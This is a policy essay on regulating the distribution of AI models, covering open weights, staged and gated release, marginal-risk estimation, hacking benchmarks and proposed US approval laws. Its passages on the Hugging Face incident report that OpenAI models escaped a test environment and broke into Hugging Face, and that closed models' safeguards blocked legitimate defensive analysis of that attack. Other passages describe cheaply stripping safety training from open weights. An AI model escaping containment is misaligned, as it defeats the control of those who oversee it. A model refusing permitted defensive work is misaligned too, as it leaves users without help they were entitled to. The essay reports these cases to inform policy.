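# Restricting how AI models are distributed: the regulatory options and the values they affect

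## How AI models reach users, and where a regulator can step in

Restrictions on the distribution of AI models are rules that limit who may obtain a trained AI system, in what form and on what terms. With hosted access, a developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets people use it through a website or programming interface. A developer can also publish the model as files that anyone can download and run. Governments that worry about AI helping with fraud, cyberattacks or weapons can limit both kinds of distribution by requiring approval before release, controlling exports, regulating the sites that host models, or confining access to vetted users. Each of these measures applies to a particular party at a particular stage of a model's path from developer to user.

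### Weights, code and the cost of running a model

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, software runs huge amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights slightly each time the model predicts the next piece of a word badly. The code is separate and far smaller. Inference code loads the weights into memory and does the arithmetic that turns a question into an answer. To recreate the weights from scratch, someone would need the training code and the training data.

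Anyone with a model's weights and some inference code can run the model, study its internals and fine-tune it, which means changing it by further training. The code alone is of little use without the training data and a great deal of computing power. Debates about distribution are therefore mostly about weights. This is also why Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, prefer the term "open-weight" to "open source" for most public releases. For example, Meta releases its Llama models with weights and inference code but no training code, under a restrictive licence.

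Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop but much less to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) priced the hardware for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights. Running it takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at about $25,000 each, or about $200,000 plus the cost of servers. Most individuals could not afford that, but a university department or a well-funded criminal group could. Customers could also use the same model without buying chips, by paying a hosting company about $5 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $16 per million of output in early 2025.

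Training a model takes far more computation than generating one answer because training repeats the calculation over many more tokens. Meta trained its 65-billion-weight LLaMA model on 1.4 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running the model does, so the training run took about as much computation as generating 4.2 trillion tokens. Generating a thousand-token answer takes about one four-billionth of that.

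Compression further reduces the hardware needed to run a model. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) traces how llama.cpp, a free program that Georgi Gerganov started in March 2023, used compression to run LLaMA on ordinary processors. Compression makes the weights less precise and sometimes lowers the model's quality.

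### Following one file

Until OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, one of its two open-weight models from August 2025, it alone decided who could have the file. A government could have ordered the company to test the model, report the results, delay the release, or not publish. Only before release can a single order to one company control everyone's access to a model. The EU's AI Act already imposes some duties at this stage. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains that developers must document their models for those who build on them. Models under a free and open-source licence are generally exempt unless they pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

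OpenAI then put the weights on Hugging Face, the largest model hub, and on Microsoft's cloud at the same time, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). A hub gives a copy to anyone who requests one. A regulator could order it to delete the file, check who is downloading, or screen uploads. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) studied how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai already police uploads, and found licences, access restrictions and automated moderation in use. They consider these practices important but limited. One difficulty is that a model can both "contain" illegal content and serve as an open-ended tool, so a moderator cannot judge it just by looking at it, as they might a photograph.

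Microsoft runs gpt-oss for its cloud customers, so a regulator could require it to identify them, keep records and cut off abusers, as it could require of OpenAI for a model OpenAI hosts itself. But these rules would cover only Microsoft's own customers. A government agency can run gpt-oss on classified machines with no outside connection and without negotiating a usage policy with OpenAI, and anyone else with the hardware can also run it on their own machines.

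Next, somebody fine-tunes a copy, perhaps to handle medical notes or a minority language, or to remove its refusals, and uploads the result under a new name. A regulator could require this downstream developer to test and label the new version, or make them liable for it, if it can find them. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. A regulator can therefore learn little about modified versions from safety tests of the original. Fine-tuning the largest models takes serious hardware and skill, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, observe that one capable team can strip the safeguards and republish the model for everyone else.

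The last channel is a file-sharing network such as BitTorrent, where users' computers pass pieces of the file directly to one another. No company stores the whole file, so a regulator has no operator to serve with an order. A government can pursue individuals who share the file or have internet providers block the sites that list it, but both methods are slow and only partly effective. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds no shared point at which anyone could monitor the file's use once it is on a private machine, and falls back on regulating the chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, arguing that weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges".

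Lee and colleagues show that even local use depends on a small number of organizations. The founding team of llama.cpp joined Hugging Face in February 2026, so one company is now central to storing the models, converting them to the right format and loading them. A government could pressure that company, but this would make local use less convenient rather than impossible, because the software is open source and widely copied.

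### From fully closed to fully open

Developers have several options for releasing an AI model between keeping it secret and letting anyone download it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) puts these options in an order that a lot of later work has adopted.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | Google's Imagen, at first | Everything |
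| Gradual or staged | Successive versions over months | GPT-2 | Whether the next version comes out |
| Hosted | A website or app | Midjourney | Who uses it, and with what filters |
| Cloud or programming interface | Queries from their own software, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 | The same, plus limits on volume |
| Downloadable | Weights, but not every component | Meta's OPT-175B | Licence terms, which are hard to enforce |
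| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | GPT-J | Very little |

The ordering is useful, but it mixes separate questions. Staged release is about when people get a model, while the rows below it are about what they get. Solaiman treats who gets it as a further question, since a developer can limit either a hosted model or a download to approved users. For a regulator, the most important line is between the programming interface and the download, because below it other people hold copies of the model instead of sending requests to the developer's machines.

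### What a download ends

A provider of hosted access has four main controls, and with each downloaded copy it gives them up:

- It can monitor use, spot patterns of abuse and trace an incident to an account. Nobody reports back from a private copy.
- It can revoke access or slow down a suspicious user. A downloaded copy needs no account.
- It can update the safeguards for everyone at once when someone finds a way around them. With open weights it can publish a better version, but users of the old one may ignore it, and those who liked the flaw certainly will.
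- It can withdraw the model altogether.

A developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot undo this later, because it has no way to find and delete other people's copies. Hubs can delete the copies they host, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual misusers, but a determined person needs only one surviving copy.

Even so, hosted access is not fully secure. Researchers have removed a closed model's protections through its provider's paid fine-tuning service, although a provider can detect this and close the account. Weights can also be stolen or leaked. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

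Running a model locally gives the user control that the provider would otherwise have. The user can keep sensitive data on their own systems and count on having the same version next year. A hospital might want this independence, even though it worries a regulator.

### GPT-2: holding the weights back

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million weights. It feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's own account of those nine months. Staff watched forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. Four outside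 institutions studied misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text, under negotiated legal agreements or through a secure interface.

The monitoring found some discussion of misuse, mostly among people with little technical understanding, but no direct misuse on public forums. This may be because the delay helped or because GPT-2 was never very dangerous. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that the method also could not detect misuse by state agencies or sophisticated criminals.

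Meanwhile, a student at the Technical University of Munich replicated GPT-2 and, after talking to researchers, decided not to publish it. Students at Brown University published their replication, partly to show that it could be done. By the end, OpenAI itself held that "security through obscurity" no longer worked for GPT-2, since motivated people could reproduce it. The delay therefore gained months, and its value depended on how people used that time and on the release's marginal risk, meaning the harm it would have added to what existing tools already allowed.

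### LLaMA: approving each recipient

In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion weights, under a noncommercial research licence and said it would decide on access case by case (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). Approved researchers received copies of the weights. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the model on the message board 4chan, and CyberScoop reported that it was soon available through various torrents. When Vice asked about the leak, Meta did not deny it and defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*).

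Meta relied on copyright law. GitHub's *DMCA takedown policy* explains that US law shields a site from liability for what its users upload if it removes material on notice. This gives the site a strong reason to comply. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice about a single repository, llama-dl, adding that most of its copies infringed too. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. The owner of llama-dl filed a counter-notice eleven days later, disputing that the material infringed anything. The takedown applied only to GitHub and did not affect the torrents.

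Law-abiding people were arguably affected most. A Stanford team had fine-tuned LLaMA into a model called Alpaca, and *Runaway LLaMA* reports that the team held back Alpaca's weights while discussing the matter with Meta. Anyone with bad intentions could still use the leaked LLaMA file.

In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (U.S. Senate, 2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask how many researchers the company had approved for access to the model, and whether it had considered offering an interface instead of the weights. They thought the leak of the weights was predictable. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) agreed in *Democratising AI*, and warned against judging a sharing policy by its stated intent.

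Suppose, for example, that each recipient has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking the file. The chance of at least one leak is about 2 per cent with four recipients and over 99 per cent with a thousand. Vetting can lower the risk from each recipient, but a developer that gives full copies to a large research community still needs almost every recipient to stay careful indefinitely. Developers still use both staged and gated release, and they argue about the details in large part because of these two episodes.

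### Who has something at stake

Safety is the reason for restricting distribution, but three other values also affect the decision. One is research freedom, which matters mainly to scientists outside the developer. Some of their work, such as tracing how a model arrives at an answer, requires the model's weights and can't be done through an interface.

Developer freedom is the freedom of firms, public bodies and hobbyists to adapt models and run them on their own machines, and of the original developer to publish. Accountability matters to people harmed by a model, and to the courts and regulators that act for them, because they need someone to answer for the damage. Bengio and colleagues find it unclear who that should be once someone other than the original developer has modified an open-weight model.

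These values can conflict. Seger and colleagues point out that if the public is given a say and prefers to restrict some AI systems, respecting its choice means fewer people can take part in building them.

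## Estimating the harm a restriction would prevent

Restricting a model prevents only the harm that would not happen without that model. If a fraudster already writes convincing emails with a model downloaded last year, withholding a newer one changes little, even if it is better. The relevant measure is the release's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people can already cause without it.

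Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. It has six steps:

1. Name the threat: what someone would do with the model, who they are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. List the defences that already work against it.
4. Gather evidence of what the open model adds, compared with closed models and with tools such as a search engine.
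5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

In the phishing case, an open model might let the fraudster write a thousand personal emails in the time one used to take. But spam filters, browser warnings and banks' checks on unusual payments stop much phishing no matter who wrote it, so the number of victims would probably rise by less than the number of emails. A study that measures only how persuasive the emails are doesn't account for these defenses. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed published work on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found it insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models. Two years later, Tse and colleagues thought most evaluations still failed to compare models systematically with a baseline.

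### Naming the attacker

The same model can add a lot for one person and nothing for another. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices answered questions about biosecurity. Those with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate as those with only an internet search. A trained virologist would presumably have gained much less. (Nor does a correct answer amount to a weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill.)

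An estimate of harm has to assume a specific attacker, but developers often don't describe one. Zhang collected every description of an attacker in the safety policies of twelve AI developers, covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Magic, a small AI company, had the most specific description, a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million of computing on attacking critical infrastructure. Amazon's policy mentions "a non-subject matter expert" for weapons. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe an attacker. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not published such descriptions, although they are the least able to correct a mistake after release.

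This makes results hard to compare. If one laboratory measures how much its model helps a novice and another measures how much its model helps a graduate student, the two figures can look like measurements of the same risk even though their baselines differ. Zhang proposes that developers fill in a profile with six attributes before they begin testing, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial.

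| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing interfaces | Makes breakthroughs in what AI can do |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has intuitive mastery of the field |
| Organizational capacity | One person or a small cluster | An institution of a hundred or more people |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large facilities kept running for years |
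| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under a day | Over six months |

Suppose a regulator is worried about ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. It might specify a group of about eight people who can run their own copy of a model, know how to gain initial access to a company's network, and have $50,000 and a month to spend. Because the group can already get into the network, the test should start inside it. The group's money and time determine how many attempts the model should get. That number matters because a model with a 10 per cent chance of success on each attempt has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, if the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures.

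Describing attackers by separate attributes also helps when they don't fit a simple scale from weak to strong. Zhang's example is a small cell of extremists with little money or equipment but considerable expertise and patience. A policy that classes them only as "low-resourced actors" could easily understate the threat they pose.

Tse and colleagues sort attackers more coarsely, into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and focus more on how these groups interact. Modified copies circulate, so a developer can't assume that ordinary users will have only the original version. Under their framework, developers should therefore test the most dangerous version that a well-resourced actor could make from the weights, and treat an open model as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. The framework also takes into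 account how well the society receiving the model could withstand an attack, so the same model might be acceptable in one year and not in another. Z.AI, which makes the open-weight GLM models, co-wrote the framework. Its support for a lower threshold is somewhat more convincing because it has a commercial interest in open release.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded (Uren, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026). Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

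The researchers took the role of an attacker and trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the resulting models with closed models and other open models on tests of dangerous capabilities.

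Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open models, it might have slightly increased the biological capabilities available, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. Zhang gives figures for one biology test, which covers practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. On that test, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. Two open models that had already been released, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

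The comparison with o3 helps assess whether gpt-oss is dangerous at all. It is of little use for estimating marginal risk, because o3 was available only as a hosted model under OpenAI's control. The comparison with the open models DeepSeek and Kimi is the relevant one for that, and it suggests that withholding gpt-oss would have prevented little biological harm. But this is partly because other developers had already released models that scored nearly as well as experts on the test.

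OpenAI was judging its own product, so outside figures are useful. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later ran several models on two hacking tests: CVE-Bench, which uses known software flaws, and Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges. It tested gpt-oss as released, without OpenAI's extra training.

| Model | Weights | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
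| GPT-5 | Closed | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| gpt-oss | Open | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Open | 36.0 | 35.5 |

DeepSeek R1-0528 came out about two months before gpt-oss, which scored 6 points higher on one test and 14 points higher on the other. So gpt-oss probably did make somewhat better hacking help available for download, at least compared with DeepSeek. But Kimi K2 Thinking overtook gpt-oss on CVE-Bench that November. By then, a ban on gpt-oss alone would have left an open model with a higher score on that test available.

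### When small additions pile up

Tse and colleagues point out a problem with this reasoning. Each release can look acceptable compared with the one before it while the total risk grows a lot. For example, a rule might allow any open model that scores no more than 3 points above the best existing one on a test of dangerous skills. Ten releases that each add 2 points would all pass, and together they would raise the best available score by 20 points.

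A defender of marginal risk can reply that refusing the tenth release would not undo the other nine, so a decision about that release alone should count only the last 2 points of increase, which are all it can prevent. This seems correct for a single developer or a single order, but not for a law. A law that would have covered all ten releases should be compared with a world in which none of them happened, and could have prevented the whole 20 points. In practice it would prevent less, since some of the developers would be in other countries.

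A second reply is to keep the marginal comparison and add a check that doesn't shift with each release. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the accumulated trend has changed the threshold for release. A regulator could also compare each new model with what was available on a fixed date, or set a level of capability that no open model may exceed, regardless of what else is on the market. The last option fully solves the problem, but it would sometimes block a model that adds no risk beyond that of existing models.

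Defences might also improve as fast as the models do, partly because defenders can use the models too. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment broke into Hugging Face. Uren reports that the company tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.AI, on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A restriction on GLM-5.2 would have removed this option, so an estimate of the harm a restriction would prevent has to subtract the harm that open models help prevent. One incident can't show that defenders gain as much as attackers overall, and experts in an early poll cited by Zhang leaned towards the view that attackers have the advantage in the short term.

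### How long the difference lasts

Even a large difference matters less if another developer will publish an equally capable open model next month. The usual way to estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones is to take a new open model, find the closed model it performs like, and count the months between their releases. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, earlier cited outside data that put the general gap at four to eight months.

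AISI has since made its own measurements for hacking. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between leading open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, which range from suitable for a technically minded beginner to requiring ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released that February. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind.

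The higher figure comes from simulated company networks. The main one, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps from first foothold to full takeover, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On these networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not the best of its time. The range of four to seven months therefore describes the best open model. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

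The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The hypothetical ransomware group with $50,000 could pay for over a thousand runs with GLM-5.2, so its main constraint would be the risk of getting caught. A low price can add to harm even when a model can't do anything new, though the cheapest model here was also the weakest on the network.

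AISI warns against applying these results to fields other than hacking. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it notes that the true gap between open and closed models may be slightly smaller. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before April 2026, when AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. AISI did not claim that open models would repeat those jumps on the same schedule.

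### Testing the forecast

One of the April jumps can be used to check the estimated lag between closed and open models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, on 7 April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. If open models trail by four to seven months, an open model should have matched that result between early August and early November.

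It happened slightly sooner. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model completed the network in 1 of 10 attempts. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot later released the weights. If Moonshot kept to its planned date, the delay was a little over three and a half months.

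But one success is a low standard for comparing models. On average Kimi K3 reached step 17, close to the 16 reached by Claude Opus 4.6, which dates from February. By typical performance, then, Kimi K3 was more than five months behind, which is within the predicted range. Ten attempts are also too few to distinguish the models by their number of successes, since a model with a true success rate of 30 per cent would succeed at most once in about 15 per cent of such tests.

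A fuller match came with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched in October and released as open weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks. The delay was about five months. According to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026), Kimi succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on a small company network and Mythos 5 in 2, while on a harder version only Kimi succeeded, once. Each successful attack cost about $42. The forecast was therefore reasonably accurate, even across the April jump.

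Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot tried to reduce the danger by cutting hacking data before it released the weights. The model might have been more capable without those cuts, but it still reached the level of Mythos 5 and refused none of AISI's hacking tasks. A regulator would be unwise to accept a developer's claim that it has reduced a model's hacking skills without testing the model.

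Kimi K3 also shows that measuring a model only against the frontier can understate the harm it could do. Tse and colleagues recommend lighter checks for releases well below the best closed models, and Kimi K3 was well below them. The leading US models averaged 28.5 steps on the same network. On a test of attacks on the software inside the Chrome browser, they took full control in about 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 never did. Yet Kimi K3 could take over a small, badly defended company network by itself, given a first foothold, and the existence of stronger models does not make companies with such networks any safer from it.

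Closed models have since improved again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over its hardest network in every completed run. This network has stronger security than The Last Ones and, unlike it, no deliberately planted way in. Kimi K3.1 Pro failed on it. If open models lag by four to seven months, one would do the same between April and July 2027, counting from the report's publication on 1 December. Martin notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

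### From test scores to an estimate

With these pieces, a regulator can make a rough estimate for one kind of attacker and one kind of attack:

harm prevented = *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *D* × *T*

A restriction that worked perfectly would prevent harm of *N*(*p*₁ − *p*₀)*DT*, where *N* is the number of attempts per month, *p*₁ the chance of success with the new model, *p*₀ the chance with the best alternative, *D* the average damage per success and *T* the number of months until an equivalent model is available anyway. To use invented figures, suppose that small criminal groups make 200 attempts a month, that the model raises their chance of success from 2 to 3 per cent, and that each success costs the victim $500,000. The model would then add two successes and $1 million of damage a month, so the restriction would prevent $5 million of harm over five months. Leaving out *p*₀ would attribute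 every success to the model and raise the estimate to $15 million.

The formula treats a delay as only postponing harm, which can understate the delay's value. If defenders use the extra months to repair weaknesses, *p*₁ will be lower when the open model arrives. If they don't, the delay is worth much less. There is some sign that defenders do use such time. Uren notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have given selected security firms early access to advanced models, and that the developers of the Linux operating system disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days in July 2026. AI tools probably found them, although nobody has confirmed it.

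Tests of models don't measure *N* or *D*, which have to come from crime statistics and insurance claims. They are only a rough guide to *p*₁, because AISI's networks have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Success rates against real companies could be much lower. It is also easy to choose the wrong *p*₀. AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but most criminals can get only the versions with safeguards on. Their realistic alternative to Kimi K3 was often GLM-5.2, which averaged 11 steps on the network, so for them Kimi K3 added about six steps.

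A regulator can correct such guesses for ransomware as evidence comes in, but not for a biological attack that has never happened. Zhang recounts that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. The same month, the machine learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can reveal danger but can't establish safety. For harms like these, *p*₁ − *p*₀ might plausibly be one in a thousand or one in a million, so the estimate of deaths prevented varies by a factor of a thousand even before anyone considers the restriction's downsides.

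## Requiring approval before a model is released

When risk estimates vary this much, the outcome of an approval process can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a law forbids the release of any model with more than a 1 per cent yearly chance of contributing to a disaster, and the evidence on a new model is consistent with any figure from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The developer can't release the model if it must show that the risk is below the limit, but the government can't stop the release if it must show that the risk is above the limit.

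In a strict approval system, a developer has to wait for the government's permission before releasing a model, much as a drug company does before selling a drug. In a weaker one, the developer can release the model unless the government intervenes. Both need rules on which models are covered, who tests them, how much risk is acceptable and who can block a release. In December 2026 the US Congress had several competing sets of rules before it. EU law already lets regulators intervene but does not make developers wait for permission.

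### From licensing to monitoring and back

In 2023 OpenAI called for governments to license the most powerful models, as the think tank CSIS notes in *Toward a Federal Framework*. The Biden administration moved more slowly on open weights, asking the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to study them. The agency's July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. NTIA advised the government to collect evidence, choose indicators of growing danger, and restrict access to weights only if those indicators warranted it. AISI's 2026 measurements of how fast open models catch up at hacking are evidence of this kind.

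In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. Developers would have had to assess the risks and put reasonable safeguards in place before release, subject to outside audits (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state Board of Frontier Models. Developers would have made the first judgement themselves, so the bill did not amount to a licensing system.

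Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He agreed that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe" but wanted rules based more firmly on evidence, and objected that a law based on size and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state legislators then put more weight on transparency and less on liability. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws.

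Federal interest revived in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing such risks. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a long draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Seven weeks later, they introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this fast for Congress.

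By early December there were three serious bills. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

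### Which models the rule covers

Training compute is the easiest criterion to apply, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. But compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the EU's threshold. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, but V3 uses only 37 billion of its weights for any one token, so training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Yet DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and R1 is much better at reasoning than the Llama model.

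Modified versions are even harder to cover. SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new one only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only after using more than a third of the original training compute. Someone who spends $200 to remove a model's safety training falls far below both thresholds. Lower thresholds would cover a huge number of harmless fine-tuned models. Regulators deciding whether to approve a model therefore have to judge it by what others could turn it into, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss.

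A rule could instead cover every model that shows a dangerous ability in tests. This is closest to what a regulator cares about, but a model has to be tested before anyone knows whether the rule applies to it. A sensible compromise is to use compute or spending to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which ones need restricting. The compute or spending threshold should then be fairly low, because a harmless model above it would only have to be tested.

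A third possible criterion is the developer's size, which mainly serves to exempt small firms. The June draft applied only to developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and required those above $500 million to publish safety frameworks. The state laws use revenue only to decide which "large" developers have extra duties. But a revenue threshold can miss a new laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sold nothing. The July version of the FRONTIER Act used spending on research and development instead, according to Obernolte's office (2026) in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*. That seems better, although a developer that spends little could still build something dangerous.

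### Who does the testing

The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would instead rely on independent verification organizations. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had argued in September for independent monitors within the companies. Senators negotiating a separate bill that month were divided over who should do this oversight, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

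Private testers could add capacity quickly if there were enough of them, but they depend for business on the companies they test. Under Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department to qualify. The laboratory could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and they would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). But a laboratory that disliked a result could hire a different evaluator next time. Bullock, who works at the legal research group LawAI, expects evaluators under such a system to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Licensing evaluators, as the FRONTIER Act would, would make this less likely but wouldn't remove the incentive.

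Government testers don't depend on repeat business, but there may be too few of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an approval requirement will be effective only if CAISI, the agency that would run it, has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that because there are about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private system built from nothing. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the government start the work and gradually hand it over to approved private firms. This is probably the best order, since starting with private firms would mean waiting for a market that does not yet exist.

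Staff are scarce, and so is time. Moonshot's schedule for Kimi K3 gave outsiders about eleven days to test the hosted model before the weights were due out. An approval rule could require a testing period like this and make it longer. Because the developer could earn money from the hosted model in the meantime, the delay would cost it less than a ban on any use.

### What must be proved, and to whom

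The four proposals differ most in what has to happen before a release and who can prevent it.

| Proposal | Who tests | What a release requires | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | An evaluation, but no binding federal safety standard | The government |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Government approval | The government, by refusing approval |
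| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Meeting safety standards set by the government | The Commerce Secretary |
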